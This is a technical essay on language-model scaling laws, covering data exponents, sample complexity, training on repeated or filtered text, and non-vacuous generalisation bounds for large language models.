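Bottou and Bousquet also explain why developers accept some optimisation error. They call a learning problem large-scale when it is limited by computing time rather than by the number of examples. In such problems, a rough optimiser can reach a lower test error than a precise one because it can process more new examples in the same time. They show this for models that are linear in their parameters. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates after each randomly chosen example, was the worst of their four algorithms at minimising the training error and among the best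 at lowering the test error. Most pretraining is large-scale in this sense, so the token counts in a scaling law come from training that leaves some of the information in the text unused.

### Is one half a ceiling?

Hoffmann and colleagues compare their model exponent with the 1/N^(1/2) rate for two-layer networks, and their data exponent with the 1/D^(1/2) rate for stochastic gradient methods. The fitted exponents are all below one half. The model and data exponents are 0.34 and 0.28 in the original fit, and 0.35 and 0.37 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

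The appendix describes the convergence rate as "lower-bounded" by 1/D^(1/2), and the fitted data exponent as "far from the known lower-bound". The bound applies to the error. If the error cannot shrink faster than 1/√D, the exponent can be at most 0.5. This reading fits the rest of the passage, including the advice to seek methods that raise the exponents. Reading 0.5 as the exponent's minimum would contradict the fitted value, which is lower.

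An exponent of 0.5 is a ceiling only under certain conditions. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, prove that after T noisy steps the error on the hardest convex function is at least of order 1/√T. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one. If the function also curves upwards by some minimum amount everywhere, the bound drops to order 1/T, which would allow an exponent of 1. A transformer's loss is not convex in its parameters, so neither bound applies to it directly.

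The same appendix assumes that the rate does not depend on the number of parameters, which is why N does not appear in the data term. For convex problems, whether this holds depends on the shape of the region that the optimiser searches. Agarwal and colleagues get a bound that does not depend on the dimension d when the region is a ball, but one of order √(d/T) when it is a cube. This makes it less surprising that Videau and colleagues found that the effects of model size and data are linked.

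On a single fixed source of data, theory allows learning much faster than 1/√m. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, prove that for a finite class of rules, the excess error can fall exponentially on every distribution, at a rate that depends on the distribution. Because computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, the transformers of a given size form a finite, though enormous, class. The theorem covers yes-or-no labels and an ideal learner, but if something like it holds for predicting tokens, an ideal learner would not follow the power law in D forever. There is no reason to expect to see the exponential decline, since the theorem puts no limit on how much data is needed to reach it.

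It remains unclear why the measured exponents are below 0.5. Imperfect optimisation and the range of the data may each contribute. β may also reflect how often rare items occur in the text. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives β = z/(1 + z) in a toy model where item frequencies follow Zipf's law (a power law in frequency rank) with exponent z. Matching the refit's β would require z ≈ 0.58. The paper acknowledges that its model is unrealistic for deep learning and that the relation may be an artefact.

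### How much data a lower loss takes

To get a data requirement, call the data term ε and solve B/D^β = ε for D:

D = (B/ε)^(1/β).

The number of tokens therefore grows as 1/ε to the power 1/β. A small change in β has a large effect:

| Data exponent β | Where it comes from | Data to halve the data term | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAC rate when a rule in the class fits perfectly | 2 times | 10 times |
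| 0.5 | PAC rate for an arbitrary distribution | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.366 | Refit of the Chinchilla runs | 6.7 times | 540 times |
| 0.285 | Original Chinchilla fit, unrounded | 11.4 times | 3,200 times |

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the refit, halving the data term would take about 9 trillion tokens and lower the loss by 0.04 nats. Under the original constants, it would take about 16 trillion tokens and lower the loss by 0.07 nats.

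These factors apply only to the data term, unlike the factor of 39,000 from Hestness and colleagues, which was for halving the whole loss.

Changing β by one standard error moves the refit's factor of 6.7 to 6.0 or 7.4. Restoring the five runs, out of 245, that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded raises β to 0.45 and lowers the factor to 4.7, close to the theoretical 4. Whether those runs are included can therefore determine whether language models seem to learn much more slowly than the textbook rate or only a little more slowly.

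### Why larger models need fewer tokens

Sample efficiency is how few tokens a particular model and training method need to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues had already reported that larger models are more sample-efficient, and the Chinchilla formula has the same consequence. Take a target loss of 2.1 nats. The refit's floor is 1.817, which leaves 0.283 nats for the model term and the data term together. A larger model uses up less of this allowance, so its data term can be larger:

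| Parameters | Model term | Left for the data term | Tokens needed | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion | Over 0.283 | Nothing | No amount is enough | |
| 3 billion | 0.244 | 0.039 | 8.4 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 7 billion | 0.182 | 0.101 | 620 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 13.4 billion | 0.145 | 0.138 | 270 billion | 2.1 × 10²² |
| 70 billion | 0.081 | 0.201 | 95 billion | 4.0 × 10²² |
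| Infinite | 0 | 0.283 | 37 billion | Infinite |

The 70-billion-parameter model needs less than a sixth as much text as the 7-billion-parameter model, but about one and a half times as much compute. A model of about 13 billion parameters reaches this loss with the least compute, so a larger model makes sense only when text is scarcer than compute. Size can replace text only up to a point, since even an infinitely large model would need 37 billion tokens.

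The direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers. With the original constants, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 300 billion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model about 80 billion. Those constants also lower the smallest size that can reach the target from 2 billion parameters to 0.7 billion. The figures for 70 billion parameters are also extrapolations far beyond the fitted runs.

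The Chinchilla formula has no data penalty for larger models, because its data term is the same for every model size. Classical theory might suggest that there would be one. Bottou and Bousquet describe the usual trade-off, in which a larger family of functions contains a better approximation but has a higher estimation error, so it needs more examples to find a good member. The lack of a penalty in the formula is partly an assumption, but the data do not point to a hidden one. Videau and colleagues found that extra text helps larger models more, so if they are right, the additive formula understates the advantage of large models.

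### One source, one method, one average

A figure like "620 billion tokens for a loss of 2.1" resembles the sample complexity m(ε, δ), but it lacks most of the properties that make sample complexity a guarantee.

The data exponent is measured on one collection of text, while sample complexity covers every distribution. The distribution can change the shape of a learning curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* gives two examples for a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example. When two equally common kinds of input have different labels and lie far apart, the learner errs only if all n training examples were of the other kind, so its error is 2^−n. When inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at x has the label "yes" with probability x, the error falls towards a third, and the gap between the error and a third shrinks roughly as 1.5/n².

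PAC theory describes the highest error on any of these curves at each sample size. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the worst distribution may differ from one sample size to the next. The highest error can therefore fall as slowly as 1/n even when every individual curve falls exponentially.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their isoFLOP method on C4 and on GitHub code, with similar results. But they compared how compute should be split between model size and data, which depends only on the ratio of α to β. Doubling both exponents would greatly reduce the data requirements without changing the split, so the similar results are not evidence that β is the same for web text and code.

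The figure also depends on the training method. Sample complexity refers to the best possible algorithm, which may need far fewer examples than the algorithms people use. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review many problems where the data contain enough information but no known fast algorithm can extract it. Fast methods also differ in how much data they need. One of their examples is finding a hidden pattern in noisy four-way tables with p entries along each side. Efficient methods based on matrix decompositions need about p² samples. Methods that use the data only through noisy averages need at least p³ to remain fast, even when the tables are symmetric. With p = 100, that is ten thousand samples versus a million. Someone who measured only the second kind of method would greatly overestimate how much data the problem requires.

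The law also has no equivalent of δ. It predicts a typical loss, but an individual run can do worse. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between random starts at about 0.02 nats. A 7-billion-parameter run that far above the curve would need about 1.1 trillion tokens, rather than 620 billion, to reach a loss of 2.1. Researchers could estimate this spread by repeating runs, which is practical for small models but takes too much compute for large ones.

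The theorems count independent examples, but scaling laws count tokens, which depend on neighbouring tokens in the same document. The classical rates are also for the share of wrong answers, whereas the loss in scaling laws is measured in nats and has no upper limit, because one very confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large.

### A rare subtask

Suppose there are two archives of questions to a pharmacy, each with a yes-or-no answer. The first contains only routine questions about opening hours and stock. The second is the same, except that one question in 100,000 asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. These questions cover 1,000 pairs of medicines, all equally common. Half the pairs are safe, and no pattern separates them from the rest, so a model has to see a pair to know its answer.

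Suppose ten million questions are enough to learn the routine part. By then, a model trained on the second archive has seen about 100 questions about medicines, covering roughly 95 of the 1,000 pairs. It can only guess on the rest, with an expected loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per question. Averaged over all questions, this adds about 0.000006 nats to the loss, which is too little to notice. But the model gets about 45% of the questions about medicines wrong. It would need about 390 million questions, 39 times as many, to reduce that to 1%.

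A scaling law fitted to runs of up to ten million questions would not show this. The extra loss barely changes over that range, so the fit would include it in the floor E, and the answers would appear unlearnable.

A sample-complexity theorem does better here, but only if ε is set small enough. Its guarantee holds for every distribution, but PAC error is also an average over the distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover every input. With ε = 0.1%, a learner can fail every question about medicines and still satisfy the guarantee, because those questions are only 0.001% of the total. To guarantee 99% correct answers on them, ε would have to be one in ten million. The class must be able to label 1,000 pairs in any way, so d is at least 1,000, and the rate d/ε gives something like ten billion questions. That is about 25 times what this archive needs, since the theorem also has to cover harder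 distributions, such as ones where some pairs are much rarer than others.

Learning theorists build their worst cases in much the same way. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study problems where every input has one fixed correct label, so a learner can memorise the examples it has seen. To make learning hard anyway, they spread a small total probability over a large set of inputs and label each by flipping a slightly biased coin. The best rule in the class has a small advantage on these inputs, but with too few examples, no algorithm can tell which way the bias goes. For the classes they construct, the number of examples needed grows as K^(1/3)/ε (up to logarithmic factors), where K is the largest number of inputs on which two rules in the class can disagree, so multiplying K by eight roughly doubles the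 number needed.

Measuring the loss on medicine questions separately would reveal the pharmacy's problem, but only to someone who already knew the rare subtask existed.

### The curve as evidence about sample complexity

Some researchers use "sample complexity" more loosely. Hestness and colleagues write of error improving "as sample complexity increases", where they mean the amount of training data. Bousquet and colleagues give a serious argument for the measured curve, pointing out that people observe the learning curve for a given source in practice. To observe the PAC rate, they would have to repeat the measurement on many sources and keep only the worst result. A company that trains on web text has little reason to care about the hardest possible distribution.

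The curve also gives an upper limit on the data needed to reach a given loss on the text source it was measured on. If a training method typically reaches a loss of 2.1 after 620 billion tokens from that source, the best method needs no more than that to do equally well on the same text. This limit applies only to that source and does not specify a confidence level.

A data scaling curve does not set a lower limit on how much text is needed to reach a given loss, so it does not show that language models inherently need a lot of data. A better training method might reach the same loss with a tenth of the text. The curve also does not bound worst-case sample complexity in either direction, because the best method may need much less data on the source where the curve was measured, and every method may need much more on another source. The curve is good evidence about the sample efficiency of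 current training on ordinary text, but weak evidence about how much data learning a language requires.

Hestness and colleagues found almost the same exponent for two quite different network designs, which is the best hint that the exponent reflects the data. If many different methods had the same exponent, the data would be the most likely cause. But both designs were neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they may share the same inefficiency.

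## Training on more data, less data or repeated data

If the data exponent β is a property of language, it should stay roughly the same when developers train models differently. Hoffmann and colleagues measured it under narrow conditions, with almost no repeated text and few runs beyond 100 tokens per parameter. Since then, other groups have trained models on much more text than the compute-optimal amount, repeated the same text many times, and tried to select the most useful text.

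### Small models trained for a long time

"Compute-optimal" counts only the compute used for training. Running a finished model takes about 2N operations per token, against 6N in training, and a popular model may process trillions of tokens. A smaller model saves compute on every one of them. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore look for the N and D that reach a given loss with the lowest total compute,

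6·N·D + 2·N·D_use,

where D_use is the number of tokens that the model will read and write for its users over its lifetime.

Suppose a company wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. With the original Chinchilla constants, that model trains on about 620 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 trillion to reach the same loss, which adds roughly 0.8 × 10²² FLOPs to training but saves 2.4 × 10²² in use. Sardana and colleagues estimate the net saving at 17% of total compute. The saving in money can be larger, because generating one token at a time may use only 1% of a processor's capacity, compared with about half in training.

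Developers have greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, or about 140, 290 and 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots published open-weight models against the Chinchilla optimum, and most of them had trained on more text than was optimal for their compute.

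To test whether such long training keeps reducing the loss, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. The loss was still falling at the end of these ranges.

They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs, first using only those with up to 100 tokens per parameter and then adding the longer ones. The longer runs made extra data look less valuable, even though β rose from 0.13 to 0.24, because the fitted floor E also rose, from 0.17 to 1.45 nats. Going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.25 nats under the first fit and 0.14 under the last. So a fit to runs of ordinary length overestimates how much very long training will lower the loss. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well,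 which suggests that the formula itself is part of the problem.

### What a repeated token is worth

Long training needs a lot of text, and for most languages and many specialised subjects there isn't enough. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. Each pass is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assume that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. If that fraction is δ, the first repeat is worth 1 − δ of fresh text, the second (1 − δ)², and so on. Adding these up, with a small approximation, gives the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

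D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* = (1 − δ)/δ. D′ then takes the place of D in the data term. A fit to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.4, so each repeat loses about 6% of the value of the one before. For 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average worth of a repeated token |
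|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion | 0 |

Training for four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. With the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used, the 27 billion missing tokens raise the predicted loss by only about 0.003 nats. In one of their experiments, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a final loss 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

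Under the formula, repeating data can stop helping but can never make the model worse. In practice it can, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text (overfitting). Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and, before fitting the formula, removed the runs where they could identify it.

### Scarce text and ample compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. This is closer to the question that learning theorists ask. The researchers trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, far less than anyone would normally use for models of that size.

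With the usual training settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, which was 3.75 nats at its lowest. The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so discourages memorising. The usual strength is 0.1, but the larger models needed 3.2. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs were tuned for each model size, larger models always had a lower loss, and the fitted curve put the loss of an infinitely large model at 3.43 nats.

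They then trained several models on the same text from different random starts and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17 nats.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the improvement from strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match weight decay combined with ensembling. These figures are extrapolated to infinite size, but the models they trained reached 2.09 and 3.75. Most of the gain doesn't require running many models at once. They trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

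So the standard method had left most of the usable information in the text unused.

The 2026 work on repetition mostly revises the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fresh in the data term and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version the penalty is

P·R·N/U,

so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text. For 250 million parameters and 100 million tokens seen 16 times, it comes to 0.86 nats with the customary weight decay and 0.27 with a decay of 1.0.

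This changes the advice on how to spend compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to runs by Hoffmann and colleagues. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Refitting the constants to these single-epoch runs explained 99% and reversed the advice. Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Their formula's choice, 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs, reached a perplexity of 17.7, while the older formula's choice, 950 million parameters trained for 7 epochs, reached 19.3. This is fairly strong evidence at small scale. But in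 Muennighoff and colleagues' larger test, with 25 billion unique tokens, a model smaller than the Chinchilla formula recommended did better, so it would be good to test the new advice at that scale too.

The value of repeating data also seems to depend on the model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let R* vary with model size and with tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give an R* of about 14 for a model of 30 million parameters and 4 for one of 600 million, the largest they trained. If that trend continues, the rule of thumb that data can be repeated for up to four epochs with nearly the same benefit as new data will fail for large models. They also found that paraphrasing the text helped the smallest models more than repeating it did, but helped the larger ones less.

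Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens in any order, rather than always predicting the next one. Ni and colleagues found that for the same compute and a single epoch, the optimal training set for a diffusion model is two to five times as large as for a next-token model. But diffusion models can usefully repeat their data far more times. The fitted law predicts that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss rose.

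Some of this tolerance is probably just resistance to overfitting, which ordinary models can get in other ways. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models with ordinary ones on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 nats and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the ordinary model had 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, although the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on its true loss. Adding some masked text to ordinary training still helped, by about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

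### Choosing the text

Besides repeating the available text, one could look for text from which a model learns more per token. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that error falls slowly, as a power law, because most randomly chosen examples repeat what the model has already learned, and that discarding these examples could make the error fall exponentially.

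Their theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard to classify and give more information about where it lies than the easy examples far from it. If the learner keeps only the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller fraction of them as the pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially in the number kept. If it always keeps the same fraction, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the ordinary power law. When data are scarce, the learner should keep the easy examples instead, because the hard ones make it overfit.

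Sorscher and colleagues also found signs of faster-than-power-law improvement in practice, but in image classification, using pictures of house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10) and the much larger ImageNet collection. On ImageNet, most of the ten methods they tried for scoring examples worked poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by such scores fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less. This is a serious objection because the exponential improvement depends on discarding more and more of the data.

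Also, the improvement is in the number of examples kept. Selection of this kind saves compute, but someone still has to collect and score the whole pool, so it does not reduce the amount of data that has to exist.

The evidence from language models supports a more modest claim. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helps mainly when the source is noisy, and that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text even for tasks in ordinary English. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered version of their earlier web text. The Chinchilla formula fitted the single-epoch runs just as well, with β at 0.46 instead of 0.43. According to the perceptron theory, a fixed filter like this one should leave the power law in place, so the result doesn't refute Sorscher and colleagues, but it shows that good filtering as developers practise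 it doesn't remove the power law.

### The comparison with children

A child hears at most about 100 million words by early adolescence. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 100,000 times as much text. People often cite this gap as proof that language models learn inefficiently.

The yearly BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to those 100 million words. In 2024, entries that used more training compute tended to score higher, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about scarce text. Xu and colleagues used a simple approach with a similar amount of text. Their best 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 million tokens of web text, answered 60% of a set of science questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. But it got only 55% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 29% when choosing among four ways to continue a text.

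Children learn a language from about 100 million words, so some learners can acquire the grammar and everyday vocabulary of English without trillions. But children also see what people are talking about, get answers to their questions, and start with a brain shaped by evolution, so we don't know how well any learner could do from the words alone. Language models also learn things that children don't learn from those words, such as contract law and several programming languages. Nobody has measured how a child's loss in nats changes as the number of words grows, so the comparison gives only one rough point, which isn't enough to estimate an exponent.

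### Is β a property of the text?

If it were, different ways of training on similar text should give similar values. These are the fits so far, with the amount of text that each β implies for halving the data term:

| Fit | β | Floor E | Text to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 1.82 | 6.7 times |
| Sardana and colleagues, up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.13 | 0.17 | About 200 times |
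| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 0.24 | 1.45 | 18 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, customary weight decay | 0.43 | 1.84 | 5.1 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, same text, strong weight decay | 0.53 | 2.05 | 3.7 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, filtered text | 0.46 | 1.69 | 4.5 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.35 | 4.9 times |
| Kim and colleagues, unlimited compute | 0.23–0.24 | 1.89–1.96 | 18–20 times |
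| Xu and colleagues, infinitely large model | 0.125 | 0.31 | 256 times |

The studies differ in text, tokeniser and range, so the spread alone doesn't prove much. The two fits by Lovelace and colleagues with different weight decay are better evidence, because they use the same text and tokeniser. Changing the weight decay moved β by 0.10, about three times as much as switching to filtered text did, and moved the floor, E, by 0.2 nats. If E were the entropy of the text, it could not depend on weight decay, so at least one of the two floors must be wrong, which makes the exponent fitted with it suspect too. A higher β also doesn't mean better learning. Strong decay gave the higher β, but in single-epoch training it had a higher loss at every compute budget.

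Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that the exponent does not depend on the training method. Their three methods differed by a factor of five in how much text they needed, but the fitted exponents were almost identical. If that is right, better training lowers the constant B, and the text sets the exponent β. Perhaps exponents only agree once each method is well tuned, which would explain why Lovelace and colleagues saw a difference when they changed one setting and kept the others fixed. But each of Kim and colleagues' three curves has only four points, between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and a formula with three adjustable constants will fit four points easily. For two of the methods, the points are extrapolations. Xu and colleagues used a different formula on text from the same collection, also with strong weight decay, and got about half the exponent and a loss floor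 1.6 nats lower.

A fitted β is good enough for planning a somewhat larger run of the same kind, but not for claiming that language itself requires 6.7 times as much text to halve the data term. To support that claim, well-tuned methods would have to agree over a much wider range of data than anyone has yet used for such a comparison.

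## What generalisation bounds can prove about large models

A fitted scaling curve does not guarantee the result of the next training run, because no assumption behind it rules out a loss far above the curve. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The bound holds with a stated probability if its assumptions are met, mainly that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

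### Counting every possible model

Suppose someone fixes a model in advance and measures its loss on m independent examples, where every loss lies in an interval of width Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured average is more than t below the true average is at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²).

This is not enough for a trained model, because the training algorithm chooses the model after seeing the examples and may choose one that fits them by luck. The classical remedy is to cover every model that the algorithm could have chosen. If there are K of them, the chance that at least one is off by more than t is at most K times as large. Setting K·e^(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

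test loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence. For infinite classes, they replace ln K with another measure of the size of the class, such as the VC dimension.

The formula gives absurd results for neural networks. Take an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 pictures. The number of possible settings, K, is about 2 to the power of 53 million, so ln K is about 37 million. The formula then gives an upper limit on the error rate for new pictures that is 19 higher than the error rate on the training pictures, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A bound is called vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

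### Networks that fit random labels

Training isn't limited to a small and simple part of the class, so we can't assume on that basis that most of those settings don't matter. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using a classifier of the size just described. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and then again after replacing every label with a random one. It got 100% of the training pictures right both times, but its accuracy on new pictures fell from about 86% with the true labels to 9.8% with random ones, which is chance. A larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

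*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training reached only simple models, the random labels should have caused a high training error. The random labels also limit any bound computed only from the network's design, the training method and the number of examples, because such a bound has the same value for random and true labels. It has to hold for the random labels, where the gap was 90 percentage points, so it can't be lower than that for the true ones.

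Explicit measures against memorising did not explain the difference either. Removing both weight decay and random cropping lowered accuracy on new pictures only from 89% to 86%.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to the direction of the effect. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues gave the name "double descent" to a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in deep networks, including transformers, later that year. Linear regression shows the mechanism. With 100 training examples, random Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1, the noise adds this much to the expected squared error:

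| Parameters | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 95 | 24 |
| 105 | 25 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 parameters, essentially the only way to fit the data uses large weights to match the noise exactly. With 1,000 parameters, there are many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The total error also includes any part of the signal that the fit misses, so adding parameters does not always help. A bound that grows with the number of parameters rises during the second descent, while the test error falls.

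### Narrowing the class

The regression example suggests applying uniform convergence only to the models that gradient descent tends to choose. Many researchers tried this after 2016, usually by measuring the size of the weights instead of counting them.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of the resulting bounds got worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, updating after every single example. The test error fell as m^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. (With larger batches the bounds behaved better.)

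They then built a case where no amount of narrowing helps. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and a great many noise coordinates. One step of gradient descent gives the classifier the right weights on the signal, but its weights on the noise are a sum of the noise in the training examples. Count a score as positive if it favours the correct label:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
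|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| New | 4 | About 0 | About 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier is therefore nearly always right on new examples but wrong on every training example once its noise is reversed. Because the noise is symmetrical, the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must ignore the same datasets for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The best possible uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 1 when the true error is close to 0, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces.

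Nagarajan and Kolter found this behaviour in a two-layer network trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, but they only conjecture that deep networks in general behave this way. Their proof concerns bounds that limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, and does not cover training with explicit weight decay. In their example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with very few parameters that works just as well and has a good bound. That bound applies to the simplified classifier, not the original, and the useful bounds for language models involve the same kind of substitution.

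### Why a short description helps

The counting argument can treat models unequally. Before seeing any data, we can give each possible model h a share P(h) of the allowed failure probability δ, as long as the shares add up to at most 1. The bound for h then has ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln K.

A natural choice is to favour models that can be stored in a short file. If the file for h has L bits, let P(h) = 2^−L. (The shares add up to at most 1 provided that no file is the beginning of another.) This gives

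test loss ≤ training loss + Δ·√((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

There are few short files, so there is little chance that one of them fits the training data by luck. The number of parameters no longer appears in the bound, so a huge network gets a good guarantee if its file is small compared with the training set.

This bound can give different results for the two experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Random labels for 50,000 pictures in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all generally can't have a shorter file than that. With L = 166,000, the permitted gap is over 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network trained on the true labels might have a much shorter file, but to guarantee a gap of at most ten points with 95% confidence, the file could be no longer than 180 bytes.

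PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea. They cover a model drawn at random from a distribution chosen after training, and the penalty depends on how far that distribution is from one fixed beforehand. (Singular learning theory uses yet another measure of complexity, based on how many parameter settings give nearly the same loss.)

### The first bounds for language models

Bounds are harder to prove for text because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and because the loss has no upper limit, so there is no Δ. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) handles this dependence by counting whole documents as examples. It limits the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, so that no token has a probability near zero.

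They also needed very small files. They started from random parameters that anyone can regenerate from a seed, and allowed training to change them only through a short list of numbers, which was all they had to store. These are the results for GPT-2 small, a design with 124 million parameters, converted to nats per token:

| Model | Loss on held-out text | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the compressed form | 7.3 | 8.4 |
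| Trained normally | 3.0 | 49 |
| Random guessing | 10.8 | 10.8 |

This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but it covered a model that often wrote ungrammatical text. The normally trained model, which was much better, had no useful guarantee. Bounds for compressed models of up to 849 million parameters were between 8.3 and 8.4 nats. The paper concludes that larger models generalise better, but the differences are small and don't follow size consistently, so they support this conclusion only weakly.

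Seven months later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Tokens depend on the text before them, but the difference between the loss on a token and its expected value given that text still averages out to zero. With 1.2 trillion tokens instead of millions of documents, m is so large that the file can be large too. Ordinary quantisation, which stores each parameter in a few bits, was therefore enough, even for models that people actually use. At 2 bits per parameter, the guaranteed maximum was 3.0 nats for Llama 2 7B, 3.1 for the 13B model and 4.4 for the 70B model, against 10.4 for random guessing.

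The guarantee became narrower in exchange. It covers the average loss if someone kept every passage in the data and redrew only the token that follows it, but it does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative, because an approximation of it correlated at 98% with GPT-2 models' scores on other tasks. But that correlation does not apply to the bound itself, which is lowest for the smallest of the three GPT-2 models they tested (5.3 nats) and highest for the largest (7.3 nats), because larger models have longer files.

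### A constant ratio of tokens to parameters

Bounds like these make the success of scaling hard to explain. At b bits per parameter the file has bN bits, so the penalty depends on bN/D. Compute-optimal training keeps D at about 20N, so the penalty is the same for a billion parameters as for a trillion. If the true gap behaved the same way, it would eventually outweigh the improvements in training loss, but no one has seen this happen.

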